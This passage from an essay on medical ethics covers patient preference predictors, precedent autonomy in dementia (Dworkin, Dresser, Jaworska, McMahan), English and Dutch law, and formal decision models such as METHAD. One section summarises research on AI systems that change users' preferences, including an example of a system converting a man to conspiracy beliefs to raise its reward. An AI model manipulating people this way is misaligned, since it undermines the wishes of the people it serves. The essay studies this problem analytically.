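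O'Neil, another commentator, proposes a more moderate standard. According to the P4 proposal, he or she would require a prediction to use information that the patient would consider appropriately related to how her preferences were formed, or at least would not reject as inappropriate. Ruth might accept her religion as relevant but object to the hospital using her insurance status. Few people have thought about which facts should count, so requiring Ruth's approval would exclude most data, while requiring only that she not object would allow most of it. The standard also applies to personal data, since someone might resent a prediction based on her shopping history more than one based on her age.

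John's own concern, in his reply to Sharadin, is whether we endorse our preferences. He thinks we can act autonomously on those we endorse, even though facts outside our control, including demographic ones, ultimately cause very many of our preferences. His example is a woman whose churchgoing upbringing shaped many of hers. If he is right, a preference's social origin doesn't discredit it, and churchgoers who say in a survey that they want more treatment may want it wholeheartedly. On this view, the preferences to worry about are those people wish they didn't have. A survey could ask respondents which these are, but a developer would then be predicting more than their choices.

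When Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice the patient would make or the option that best fits her values, Earp and colleagues chose the values. Like Phillips and Wendler, they would set aside a predicted refusal that came from a fear of needles. Yet if a patient with capacity refuses a drug out of that fear, her doctors must ordinarily accept her refusal. So even the P4's supporters give a predicted refusal less authority than a real one. Their position also requires someone other than the patient to decide which of her predictable choices to discount.

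### People who would rather not be predicted

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds the defence by Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler convincing but raises an objection that it did not explicitly discuss. People can have preferences about how others work out their preferences. Ruth might refuse the ventilator and also hate the idea of an algorithm working that out. Acting on a correct prediction would then satisfy her wish about treatment but go against her wish about how others learn of it. Mainz claims only that this is a *pro tanto* reason against the PPP, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh.

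The objection applies only to people who have such a preference, and it applies to human surrogates as well. A patient may not want her estranged brother to decide for her, however well he knows her. Some preferences about the process also change when people learn more. According to a figure from Jardas and colleagues, cited in the P4 proposal, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after hearing that relatives often don't know what patients want. That still leaves about one patient in five for whom accuracy was evidently not the main concern.

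The proposal would answer the objection by letting people refuse a P4 in advance, rule out particular sources such as social media, or answer questions written for the purpose. This would satisfy anyone who learns about the system while she still has capacity, but it doesn't help in Ruth's case, because she had never heard of a P4. The proposal leaves open whether a P4 could infer from its training data a patient's views about being predicted. Such an inference might be useful evidence for relatives who were unsure, but running a P4 to find out whether Ruth objected to algorithms would mean doing something she might object to.

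### What the P4 was meant to change

The proposal for a P4 was largely an answer to these objections. It opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She has no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might predict that most young women with her background would not want it. A P4 trained on her own writing might predict a high chance that S would want it. According to the proposal, the P4's prediction would reflect her own reasons and values more directly, and would better meet O'Neil's standard because it uses information about her in particular.

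This answers the complaint that nothing S had ever said could have changed the result, provided that her writing actually affects the prediction. The prediction still relies on statistics, because a language model can connect a remark such as "I never want to be a burden" with refusing treatment only by having learned from what many other people wrote. Ruth's daughter also interprets her mother's remark about the cousin partly from what she knows of people in general. So an objection to any use of general patterns would apply to relatives as well as the P4. Whether a P4 is open to the narrower objection that it ignores what makes a patient different would depend on how that particular P4 performs.

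A P4 could also produce reasons, but critics and supporters disagree about how much those reasons would matter. In a 1990 email about a friend's father, for example, a patient wrote that he himself would refuse life support if he could not communicate. Earp and colleagues call the email a relevant but not decisive reason, while Starke and Jox worry that a model may only sound like the patient.

Whether the reason is his depends on where it came from. If the email is genuine, he gave that reason himself, in 1990, about a situation he had seen. But he did not apply it to the decision his doctors now face or weigh it against the other things he cared about, and the model cannot have done so for him in the way a person makes up his mind. If the model instead wrote a sentence that appears nowhere in his papers, such as "he valued his independence too much to accept this", that sentence would be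 a hypothesis about him, perhaps a good one. A hospital should therefore keep quotations separate from explanations the model wrote.

Only the patient could turn a composed explanation into his own reason, by reading it and agreeing with it. Something like this happened in Singapore, when a participant said the agent had given her words for what she was feeling. Other commentators have suggested using a P4 to fill in a draft directive for a person to correct and approve while she has capacity, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. Her approval would make the result a choice, though she might approve some of it only because it was well written.

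### Respecting someone who was once autonomous

The most basic challenge applies even if the P4 works. In *It is not about autonomy* (2025), the ethicist Marco Annoni denies that a P4 lets anyone meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost capacity. He also denies that respecting autonomy amounts to giving people the treatments they prefer. *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument he disputes. According to that argument, substituted judgment lets others respect an incapacitated patient's autonomy, and respecting it means choosing what she would choose. This requires knowing her preferences, which a P4 can identify, so using a P4 respects her autonomy. Annoni thinks most earlier critics questioned whether a P4 could identify preferences, whereas he questions the argument's first two claims.

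Annoni's main argument, as Earp and colleagues reconstruct it, concerns a patient who can decide for herself. Suppose her doctor reasonably believes she would prefer to receive a placebo without knowing it, and gives her one. If matching a person's values were enough to respect her autonomy, the doctor would have respected it, which seems plainly wrong. Annoni concludes that respect for autonomy requires the person's explicit and specific consent, which nobody else can give. In a summary of the article, *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, he says tools like the P4 could still be justified because they honour a patient's unique identity and relieve surrogates of some of their burden.

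Earp and colleagues reply that they never assumed either of the claims he attacks, and that they know of nobody who seriously reduces respect for autonomy to satisfying preferences. They aim to respect an incapacitated patient as someone who was autonomous, by following values she held or endorsed then, and they never said that she has some remaining autonomy. They argue that the placebo case fails because a patient with capacity has current choices that take priority, and deceiving her undermines them. When a patient cannot make a current choice, they say, doctors should look first to her directives and then to her more general values. They describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum, on which a decision informed by those values ranks above one based only on other people's view of her interests.

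The reply to the placebo case succeeds because a rule can require doctors to ask patients who can answer, and to use other evidence for those who can't, without permitting anyone to deceive the first group. But the reply doesn't explain why following the evidence counts as respect for autonomy rather than some other kind of decency.

Earp and colleagues point out that Annoni's standard would count many accepted practices as violations of autonomy, including advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions and the emergency treatment of unconscious patients. In most of these, the person did agree to something, if only in general terms or long ago. Consent therefore need not be specific or given at the time, but a prediction about someone who never addressed the subject involves no consent at all. Emergency treatment also involves no consent, but doctors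 can justify it by the patient's interests, so it is weak evidence that autonomy can be respected without a choice.

Part of the dispute is about what "autonomy" means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Someone who takes it to mean sovereignty, the power to consider the options and decide, will think prediction futile because a program does not restore that power. Someone who takes it to mean authenticity, or treatment that fits the patient's own preferences, can see accurate prediction as a gain. According to the survey, relying on a human surrogate is just as futile on the first understanding. Annoni seems willing to accept much of this, since he says his argument should change how people justify substituted judgment in general.

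He still has to explain why following Ruth's old values would honour her identity but not respect her autonomy, when she made her choices by those values. Earp and colleagues have to show that a prediction can belong on their spectrum even if it isn't based on any decision by the patient. Developers of a working P4 would have to show that it had identified Ruth's own values and not just typical ones.

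The answer affects how much weight a prediction should carry against other considerations. Substituted judgment normally takes priority over best interests because it is supposed to serve autonomy. Suppose a P4 gave an 80% chance that Ruth would want to stay on the ventilator, but her doctors thought the coming weeks would be painful and probably useless. If following the prediction respects her autonomy, they have a strong reason to continue despite the pain. If it only honours her identity, they may weigh that against her comfort and could reasonably stop.

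## Which should count when past wishes and present wants conflict?

While Ruth is unconscious, she has no present wants that could conflict with the refusal she once wrote. If she survives, she might have some. She would need full-time care and might never regain the capacity to make medical decisions, but she would know her family and might clearly enjoy their visits. If she then caught pneumonia and needed a ventilator again, her doctors would have to decide whether to follow her refusal even though she seemed to like her life.

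Philosophers have mostly discussed this conflict through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991. Her place in the novel she was reading jumped around from day to day, and she painted much the same picture again and again, but Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, with full capacity, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

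### Dworkin's case for the earlier wish

Dworkin's answer depends on why people should respect autonomy, and he considers two accounts in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). On the "evidentiary" account, others should respect people's choices because people usually know best what is good for them. That would give Margo's document little force, since she signed it before she had any experience of dementia. But we also let people do what they think is bad for them. Smokers who wish they didn't smoke may still smoke, and a patient may turn down a treatment she needs so that somebody else can have it.

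Dworkin therefore prefers an "integrity" account, in which autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone who cares about the shape of her whole life will care how it ends, so the right to autonomy has to cover decisions about a time when she can no longer decide. He calls this precedent autonomy.

On the same account, what Margo wants now lacks authority. Autonomy in Dworkin's sense requires a general ability to run one's life by a coherent set of values, whereas the law tests capacity for one decision at a time. A patient who has lost that general ability might still understand a choice between staying at home and moving to a nursing home. Her wishes would then be evidence of what is good for her, but nobody would have to obey them as decisions.

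Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions and later begs for one. He thinks doctors should give the man blood if he is in his right mind, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that injured the man has also deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers, Dworkin thinks the transfusion would violate his autonomy. The man regrets the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that what matters is whether he was still able to change his mind when he asked for it. Margo has lost that ability, so on Dworkin's view her earlier refusal stands.

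The example of the deranged man doesn't quite carry over to Margo. Future regret might matter only when a patient cannot make a competent choice, and that would explain both verdicts equally well. Doctors treating the man may be considering how he will feel about their decision once he recovers, but Margo will never recover to regret how she was treated. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further and argues that respecting someone's autonomy requires honouring only the desires she still has.

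Dworkin admits that his view is austere. He thinks that if a patient with dementia pleads for treatment she once refused, her right to autonomy requires others to deny it. They may be unable to bring themselves to refuse her, or may have other good reasons to treat her, but they would be acting against her autonomy.

The right also applies only if the patient once made an actual decision with her present circumstances in mind. It is not enough that a refusal would fit her character. Most people with dementia never made such a decision. A P4, however accurate, could not supply one, and Dworkin would presumably treat its prediction as evidence about the patient's best interests.

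Doctors also owe Margo care for her own good, and in *Life's Dominion* Dworkin argues that this duty, too, supports following her past wishes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a game or avoiding boredom, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about. A child's interest in playing with dolls ends when dolls stop being fun. A sailor's interest in the survival of his wooden boat doesn't depend on his feeling anything, so friends can preserve the boat for his sake after he dies. If Margo thought that ending her life in dementia would be an indignity, she had a critical interest in avoiding it. Dworkin thinks she still has that interest, even though she has forgotten it.

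The whole argument needs at least four premises:

1. The woman with dementia is the same person as the woman who signed.
2. She made a real decision about circumstances like these and did not revoke it while she could.
3. She can no longer exercise autonomy or form new critical interests.
4. Her earlier critical interests outweigh what she enjoys now.

### Dresser's case for the present patient

The law professor Rebecca Dresser rejects the claim that Margo's earlier interests outweigh her present ones. She argued in 1986 that doctors can affect only the present and the future, so they should serve the interests the patient has now. Dworkin's example of the sailor partly answers this argument, because it shows that people can still serve a past interest. But the sailor's friends can preserve his boat without harming him, while serving Margo's earlier interests would mean her death. In *Toward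 a Humane Death with Dementia*, Dresser raises the same objection to a proposal to let people refuse food and water in advance. She writes that the burden falls on a frail patient "who has no idea why food and water are no longer offered to her".

Dresser also doubts that decisions like Margo's are well informed. Her *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) cites research showing that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would damage their well-being. Many people with new disabilities adapt and enjoy life more than others expect, and caregivers report that people with dementia often adapt too. Dresser wants anyone planning ahead to hear from people who live with the condition, though she thinks even well-informed people can misjudge it.

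*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people often make decisions without knowing the outcome, and that Margo may have put her critical interests first, however pleasant her dementia proved to be. Which side is right depends on why she signed. If she signed because she expected to be miserable, she made a factual mistake, and her contentment undermines the refusal. But research on adaptation does not undermine her reason if she would have refused even knowing that she would be happy. Forms could distinguish these cases by including the question "Should doctors follow this even if you seem happy?"

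In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life, though she does not want to abolish directives.

Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, points out that we don't ordinarily consult people's former values when we decide what is good for them. A woman who left her church at 40 would be astonished if her doctors applied its teachings to her at 60. Dworkin's side can answer that she gave up her faith, while Margo lost her old values to a disease. That difference is real, but it concerns how Margo came to be as she is, and Dresser can still ask why it should justify denying antibiotics to a contented woman.

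Dresser's 1986 article also raised doubts about whether Margo is the same person she was before dementia. On one theory of identity, a person survives only while enough links of memory and character connect her earlier and later states. If dementia breaks those links, a different person signed the document, and that person had no more right than a stranger to refuse antibiotics for Margo. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but concedes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

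Buchanan and Brock offer his side a fallback. They think that if the later individual is no longer a person, in the philosophical sense of a being with certain higher mental capacities, the earlier one keeps something like a property right over her, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. But unlike a corpse, Margo is conscious and enjoys painting, so a right to decide what happens to her needs a much better defence. The identity argument may also prove too much, because if Margo were a new person, it would be unclear why she should have any claim on the old Margo's savings.

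### Jaworska and McMahan

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), argues that people with dementia may still be able to form critical interests and have the capacity for autonomy. Her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this capacity, as Dworkin describes it, combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them, and that Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second while leaving the first intact. A patient in the middle stages may still care about her family, or think it good to help others, but be too confused to work out how to act on those values. Jaworska thinks a surrogate should help the patient work that out.

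Take a woman who once valued independence above everything and refused to have her life prolonged with Alzheimer's. She has since lost her commitment to independence but still values her bonds with her family, so she has a strong interest in living. Dworkin would follow her earlier refusal because she can no longer govern her life, while Jaworska would follow the woman's present values.

It is unclear whether this helps Margo, because she could be happy and enjoy her sandwiches without valuing anything. There would be stronger evidence that she values something if she thought her painting was worth doing well, or worried about letting her teacher down. The same question would arise for Ruth if she survived. Trying to comfort one of her children would be good evidence that she still valued them, though recognising them would not prove it.

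Other critics hold views that would protect Margo's choices even if she valued nothing. Seana Shiffrin thinks that part of the point of autonomy is to let people control their experience by exercising their will, which many people with dementia can still do. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that they keep some right to decide for themselves because doing so gives them a "sense of liberty". Dworkin's defenders can reply that expressing a value matters far more than expressing a preference, so Margo's earlier decision should still override her present preferences when they conflict.

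Jeff McMahan starts closer to Dresser and ends up closer to Dworkin. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* reproduces his example of a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work. In the very early stages of Alzheimer's, she believes that living on in a demented state would be horribly degrading and worse than ceasing to exist. McMahan accepts that she remains the same individual, but he rejects the assumption that this is enough to make her old interests important interests of hers now. He thinks the special concern people have for their own past and future should weaken as the psychological links weaken, so her earlier and later selves have little stake in each other.

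McMahan sides with the earlier self, even though the later self might seem free from her wishes. His reasons are that the earlier self is rational and autonomous and that her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. He also thinks a patient with severe dementia has no strong interest in continuing to live.

This last claim is the easiest to dispute. In unpublished work summarised in her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska argues that survival can be a vital interest even for someone who is no longer a person in the philosophical sense. She thinks a period of senility at the end of a successful life can do only limited damage to that life's story, while the patient has an interest in surviving now. She adds that some refusals rest on slight reasons, such as not wanting to complicate relations with relatives the patient didn't much care for. Such refusals should give way more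 easily than those based on a conviction about dignity.

### Where the law draws the line

English law gives the earlier wish priority only under strict conditions. The best-interests test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005 gives priority to neither past nor present wishes. But a valid and applicable advance decision to refuse treatment is binding, as if the patient had capacity and refused it today. To cover life-sustaining treatment, the decision must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Ruth's sentence contains no such statement, so in England it would count only as evidence of her wishes.

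Two of the grounds in section 25 of the Act for not following a formal refusal leave some room for Dresser's view, though the Act otherwise follows Dworkin. First, the decision is invalid if the person "has done anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". The Act requires capacity to withdraw an advance decision but does not expressly require it for an inconsistent act, so Margo might undo her refusal by asking for the antibiotics. Second, the decision does not apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which the person did not anticipate and which would have affected the decision. Margo's unexpected happiness might count as such a circumstance.

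The conflict is harder in the Netherlands, where the law allows a doctor to act on a written euthanasia request from a patient who can no longer express her will. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia after putting a sedative in her coffee. The Dutch Supreme Court left the doctor's acquittal in place on 21 April 2020. The court held that the written request must ask for euthanasia in the event that advanced dementia leaves the patient unable to express her will. The other legal conditions still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may use other evidence of what the patient meant to interpret the request, but must not proceed if her behaviour or words show that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote it.

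A contented Margo would not qualify for euthanasia in the Netherlands, whatever she had signed, because she is not suffering unbearably. The English Act has no such test for refusing treatment. If her refusal met the Act's conditions, doctors would have to withhold the antibiotics however happy she was.

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". The committee that monitors the convention said in its first General Comment (2014) that when nobody can determine a person's will and preferences despite significant efforts, the best interpretation of them should replace a judgment of best interests. Neither text ranks an old will above a new preference. If "will" means settled commitments and "preferences" means present inclinations, Margo's doctors have to respect both, even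 though they conflict.

### The choice a designer has to make

A treaty can leave open whether past wishes or present wants take priority, but a program that combines Margo's document and her nurses' notes into one recommendation has to weigh them against each other. Suppose the document is ten years old and this week's notes suggest that she wants to live. If the program halves the weight of evidence every two years, the document counts for 1/32 as much as a note written today, and the program recommends antibiotics. If it counts only what she said while she had decision-making capacity, it gives the notes no weight and recommends withholding antibiotics.

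Giving recent evidence more weight makes sense in systems that learn what people like. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, analysed 1,554 cases of sustained interest in a category, drawn from records of people's online engagement. People kept returning to the category in 77% of cases. Their interest faded in 13%, which *PersonaMem-v3* treats as a reason to give the old preference less weight. The same rule suits a P4 that learns from 20 years of a patient's emails, as long as she had capacity when she wrote them. If the P4 keeps applying the rule after dementia begins, it favours the present patient, as Dresser does. Developers may not notice that they have taken a side, because weighting by date looks like ordinary maintenance.

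Weighting by competence gives Dworkin's answer if competence requires the ability to run one's life, and Jaworska's if it requires the ability to value. The P4's supporters lean towards Dworkin's answer. Earp and colleagues want to predict the preferences a patient held when she was last autonomous, but they say staff should also ask about her current attitudes, which may be clues to the earlier preferences or deserve consideration in their own right. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about whether current attitudes deserve that consideration, and a P4 built only to predict the earlier preferences would leave that question for someone else to decide.

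A designer could instead favour statements that the person had thought through. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers this for people whose judgments about who should receive a kidney changed over time. It suggests that a system should follow a change that reflects better-formed preferences and might ignore one that happened because people had stopped weighing all the information. Margo can no longer deliberate, so this rule would usually favour her document. But it would discount a directive that someone completed in a hurry, whereas Dworkin thinks autonomy protects careless choices too. It would also favour people who are good at explaining themselves.

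The remaining option is to let present distress override everything else. This follows Dresser's concern with how a decision affects the patient now, and the Dutch exception has a similar effect when distress shows that the patient is not in the state she described. But it is hard to tell what the distress is about. If Margo cries whenever a nurse inserts a drip, a program might infer that she does not want to be kept alive, when she only minds the needle.

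### When the system changes the preferences

Margo's disease changed her preferences. A system that talks to people or helps manage their care can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a system should try to achieve.

Carroll and colleagues begin with the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. It consists of states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change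 the person's θ. When no policy is best by every reachable reward function, they call the problem normatively ambiguous.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the idea at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time will therefore convert him, against his original wishes. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. A system that plans far enough ahead will influence a person if the influenced person would give better scores on average in the long run.

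Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes trust only later, so a system that plans over a short period has an incentive to use it.

The paper compares eight rules for scoring what a system does:

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
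| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences and leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her to develop further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
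| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Still permits quick manipulation, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version of the person | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

Dworkin's view of Margo resembles the initial rule and Dresser's resembles the real-time one. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how the initial rule can harm someone. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to hate it.

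Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples to show that each of these eight rules either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. They do not prove that every possible rule must fail. The examples assume that the system already knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change, so better data would not remove the difficulty. The mathematics alone may not identify the right answer either, because the same numbers with a different story can make the influence look welcome.

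Wishes about treatment are open to the same kind of influence. Some participants in the Singapore study by Sim and colleagues changed their choices after reading the agent's reasons. If developers trained such an agent on how often people came to agree with it, they would reward persuasion whether or not the agent's reasons were good.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, seems the fairest to both Margos. A policy passes only if every reachable version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

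EU<sub>θ</sub>(policy) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(inaction), for every θ

EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score under θ's reward function. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. In the pneumonia case, if inaction means giving no antibiotics, treatment fails the test because the earlier Margo objects, and she probably dies. If inaction means leaving the hospital's usual care in place, withholding antibiotics fails because the present Margo would be worse off, and she probably lives. The choice of baseline therefore decides the case, even though the rule seems neutral. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what inaction means in practice.

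Later proposals have the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. The system measures the shift as the distance between the person's expected preferences under two policies, so this rule needs a baseline too. It could restrain a persuasive chatbot, but it doesn't settle which of Margo's preferences to follow, because the system did not cause the change in them.

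*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a person's past selves. The paper suggests quickly updating the system's model of the person's values, which in Margo's case would be another way of weighting by date. It also cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would combine the values of past, present and expected future selves, each with its own weight.

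Margo could have set those weights herself while she had capacity. The disability committee's General Comment gives some support to this idea, since it says people should decide when their own directives take effect and when they end. If she had left an instruction to follow her document even if she seemed happy, that would settle the matter for Dworkin. Dresser could reply that the instruction is also a past wish, which the woman with pneumonia no longer remembers.

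## How can values and wishes be written in formal terms?

A designer who wants a program to recommend something for Ruth must first choose a notation for her sentence, her remark about the cousin and her doctors' forecast. Researchers have tried at least four: numbers for outcomes, a network of weighted influences, rules with exceptions, and arguments ranked by the values behind them. Any of them could produce a recommendation for Ruth, who is on the ventilator after her stroke, but each requires different information about her values that she never wrote down.

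### Expected utility

An expected-utility calculation scores each possible outcome by how good it would be for the patient, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. The option with the highest total is best.

Suppose comfort care, in which doctors stop the ventilator and treat Ruth's symptoms until she dies, counts as 0. That doesn't mean her death would be unimportant. It only makes comfort care the point from which the other numbers measure. Let *s* be the value of surviving with full-time care, after allowing for the weeks on machines that come first, and let −*b* be the value of dying after those weeks. Continuing treatment is then worth

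0.3*s* − 0.7*b*

and it is better than comfort care only if *s* is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times *b*. If surviving would be twice as good for Ruth as dying on machines would be bad, the calculation favours comfort care. If it would be three times as good, the calculation favours the ventilator.

Only the ratio matters, so doubling both numbers changes nothing, unlike doubling the scores in the logistic formula.

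If the forecast chance of survival is *p*, then *s*/*b* must be more than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1 when *p* is 50% and 9 when *p* is 10%. This suggests a way to find the ratio without asking anyone to put a number on *s*. While Ruth had capacity, somebody could have described the life she might have after a stroke and asked her for the lowest chance of survival at which she would accept a ventilator. An answer of 50% would mean that *s* equals *b*, and an answer of 25% would mean that *s* is three times *b*.

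Her directive does not give the ratio. If by "recover" she meant living independently, she was refusing life support even if she were certain to survive with full-time care. In that case *s* is negative, and the ventilator is the worse option at any odds. If she meant knowing her children, she was refusing life support only if she would never know them again. This confirms that she would rather have comfort care than die on machines, but it does not determine *s*. Her admiration for her cousin suggests that *s* is positive, though not that it is more than 2.33 times *b*.

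*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY that does a rough version of this arithmetic. For each action, the user estimates how pleasant the result would be for each person affected and how likely that result is. JEREMY scores the pleasantness from −2 to 2 and the likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then multiplies each pair of scores and adds up the products. Staying on the ventilator has two possible outcomes for Ruth, but the user would have to fit them into one estimate. That estimate could be "very pleasurable, not very likely", which gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, or "somewhat displeasurable, very likely", which gives −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. JEREMY also gives everyone's pleasure equal weight, because it follows the utilitarian theory that the right action produces the most net pleasure. Under substituted judgment, the daughter's feelings would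 count only as much as Ruth would have counted them.

Expected utility requires someone to list the outcomes and doctors to estimate their probabilities. The values can come from the patient herself or from a model fitted to her choices. Anyone can check the whole calculation by hand and see how much the forecast or the ratio would have to change to alter the recommendation. However, the calculation does not include the reasons for the value of *s*.

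### METHAD

METHAD, a prototype from the Technical University of Munich, is designed to reproduce the recommendations of hospital ethics committees, which usually consider several principles at once. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, based it on three principles from a well-known textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (not harming her) and respect for her autonomy. They left out the textbook's fourth principle, justice, because people disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly.

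METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes stand for things people can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) explains that each node in such a map has a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and each link has a weight from −1 to 1. For example, a weight of 0.5 on the link from stress to depression means that stress increases depression.

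The program updates all the values together, again and again. Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2021), in *FCMpy*, give the general rule, which in its simplest form is:

A<sub>i</sub>(t + 1) = f(Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>j</sub>(t) × W<sub>ji</sub>), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λx))

A<sub>i</sub>(t) is the value of node i at step t, and W<sub>ji</sub> is the weight of the link from node j to node i. To find a node's next value, the program multiplies the value of each node that influences it by the weight of the link, then adds the results. The function f, which has the same S shape as the logistic formula, converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how steep the curve is. The program stops when the values hardly change between steps or it reaches a maximum number of steps. Meier and colleagues describe METHAD's steps in much the same way. METHAD's recommendation is the final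 value of an output node, where 0 means strongly against the treatment and 1 means strongly in favour.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work for Ruth. Suppose three nodes with fixed values influence the output. Expected benefit has a value of 0.6 and a weight of 0.8, and expected harm has a value of 0.5 and a weight of −0.4. The third node is how well her written refusal fits her situation, and it has a weight of −0.7. If a user rates the fit at 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.14, and with λ = 1 the output is 0.53. If the user rates it at 0.6, the sum is −0.14 and the output is 0.47. METHAD counts an output of 0.5 or more as approval, so the recommendation would switch from continuing to stopping once the rating passed 0.4.

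The real METHAD takes up to 20 inputs. Users enter the patient's state of health and what would probably happen without the treatment. They then estimate how much the treatment could lengthen or improve her life, how much it could shorten or worsen it, and how likely each effect is. They use a slider to record whether she would prefer a longer life or a better one, and also enter her willingness to take the risk. Capacity has four levels, from "not capable" to "fully capable", so that METHAD can give some weight to the wishes of someone with partial capacity. If her capacity is impaired, users also rate how well any directive fits the decision and how well the surrogate knows her wishes.

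Ruth's doctors could fill in the medical items and her lack of capacity. They would have to guess where to put the slider, because much of what they are trying to find out is how she would trade length of life against its quality. Before rating the fit of her refusal, they would have to decide what she meant by "recover".

The team chose the nodes and links, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights and keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the answers supplied. It then combines these sets into new ones, with an occasional random change, and repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving. The network has 21 nodes and 54 links.

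The answers came from 69 cases, which Meier and colleagues took from published collections. Where a book gave no clear solution, the team's own ethicists judged what an ethics committee would most likely decide. The team rejected court rulings as a source because what is legal is not always ethical, and public surveys because a survey cannot convey the detail of a real case. To help the algorithm learn which facts mattered, they added variants of the cases with a single value changed.

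METHAD was trained on two-thirds of the cases and tested on the rest, in three rounds with different splits. On average, its output differed from the supplied answer by 0.11 on training cases and 0.23 on test cases. It was on the same side of 0.5 as the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Average error on test cases | Agreement on test cases |
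|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 0.22 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 0.18 | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 0.30 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 0.23 | 75% |

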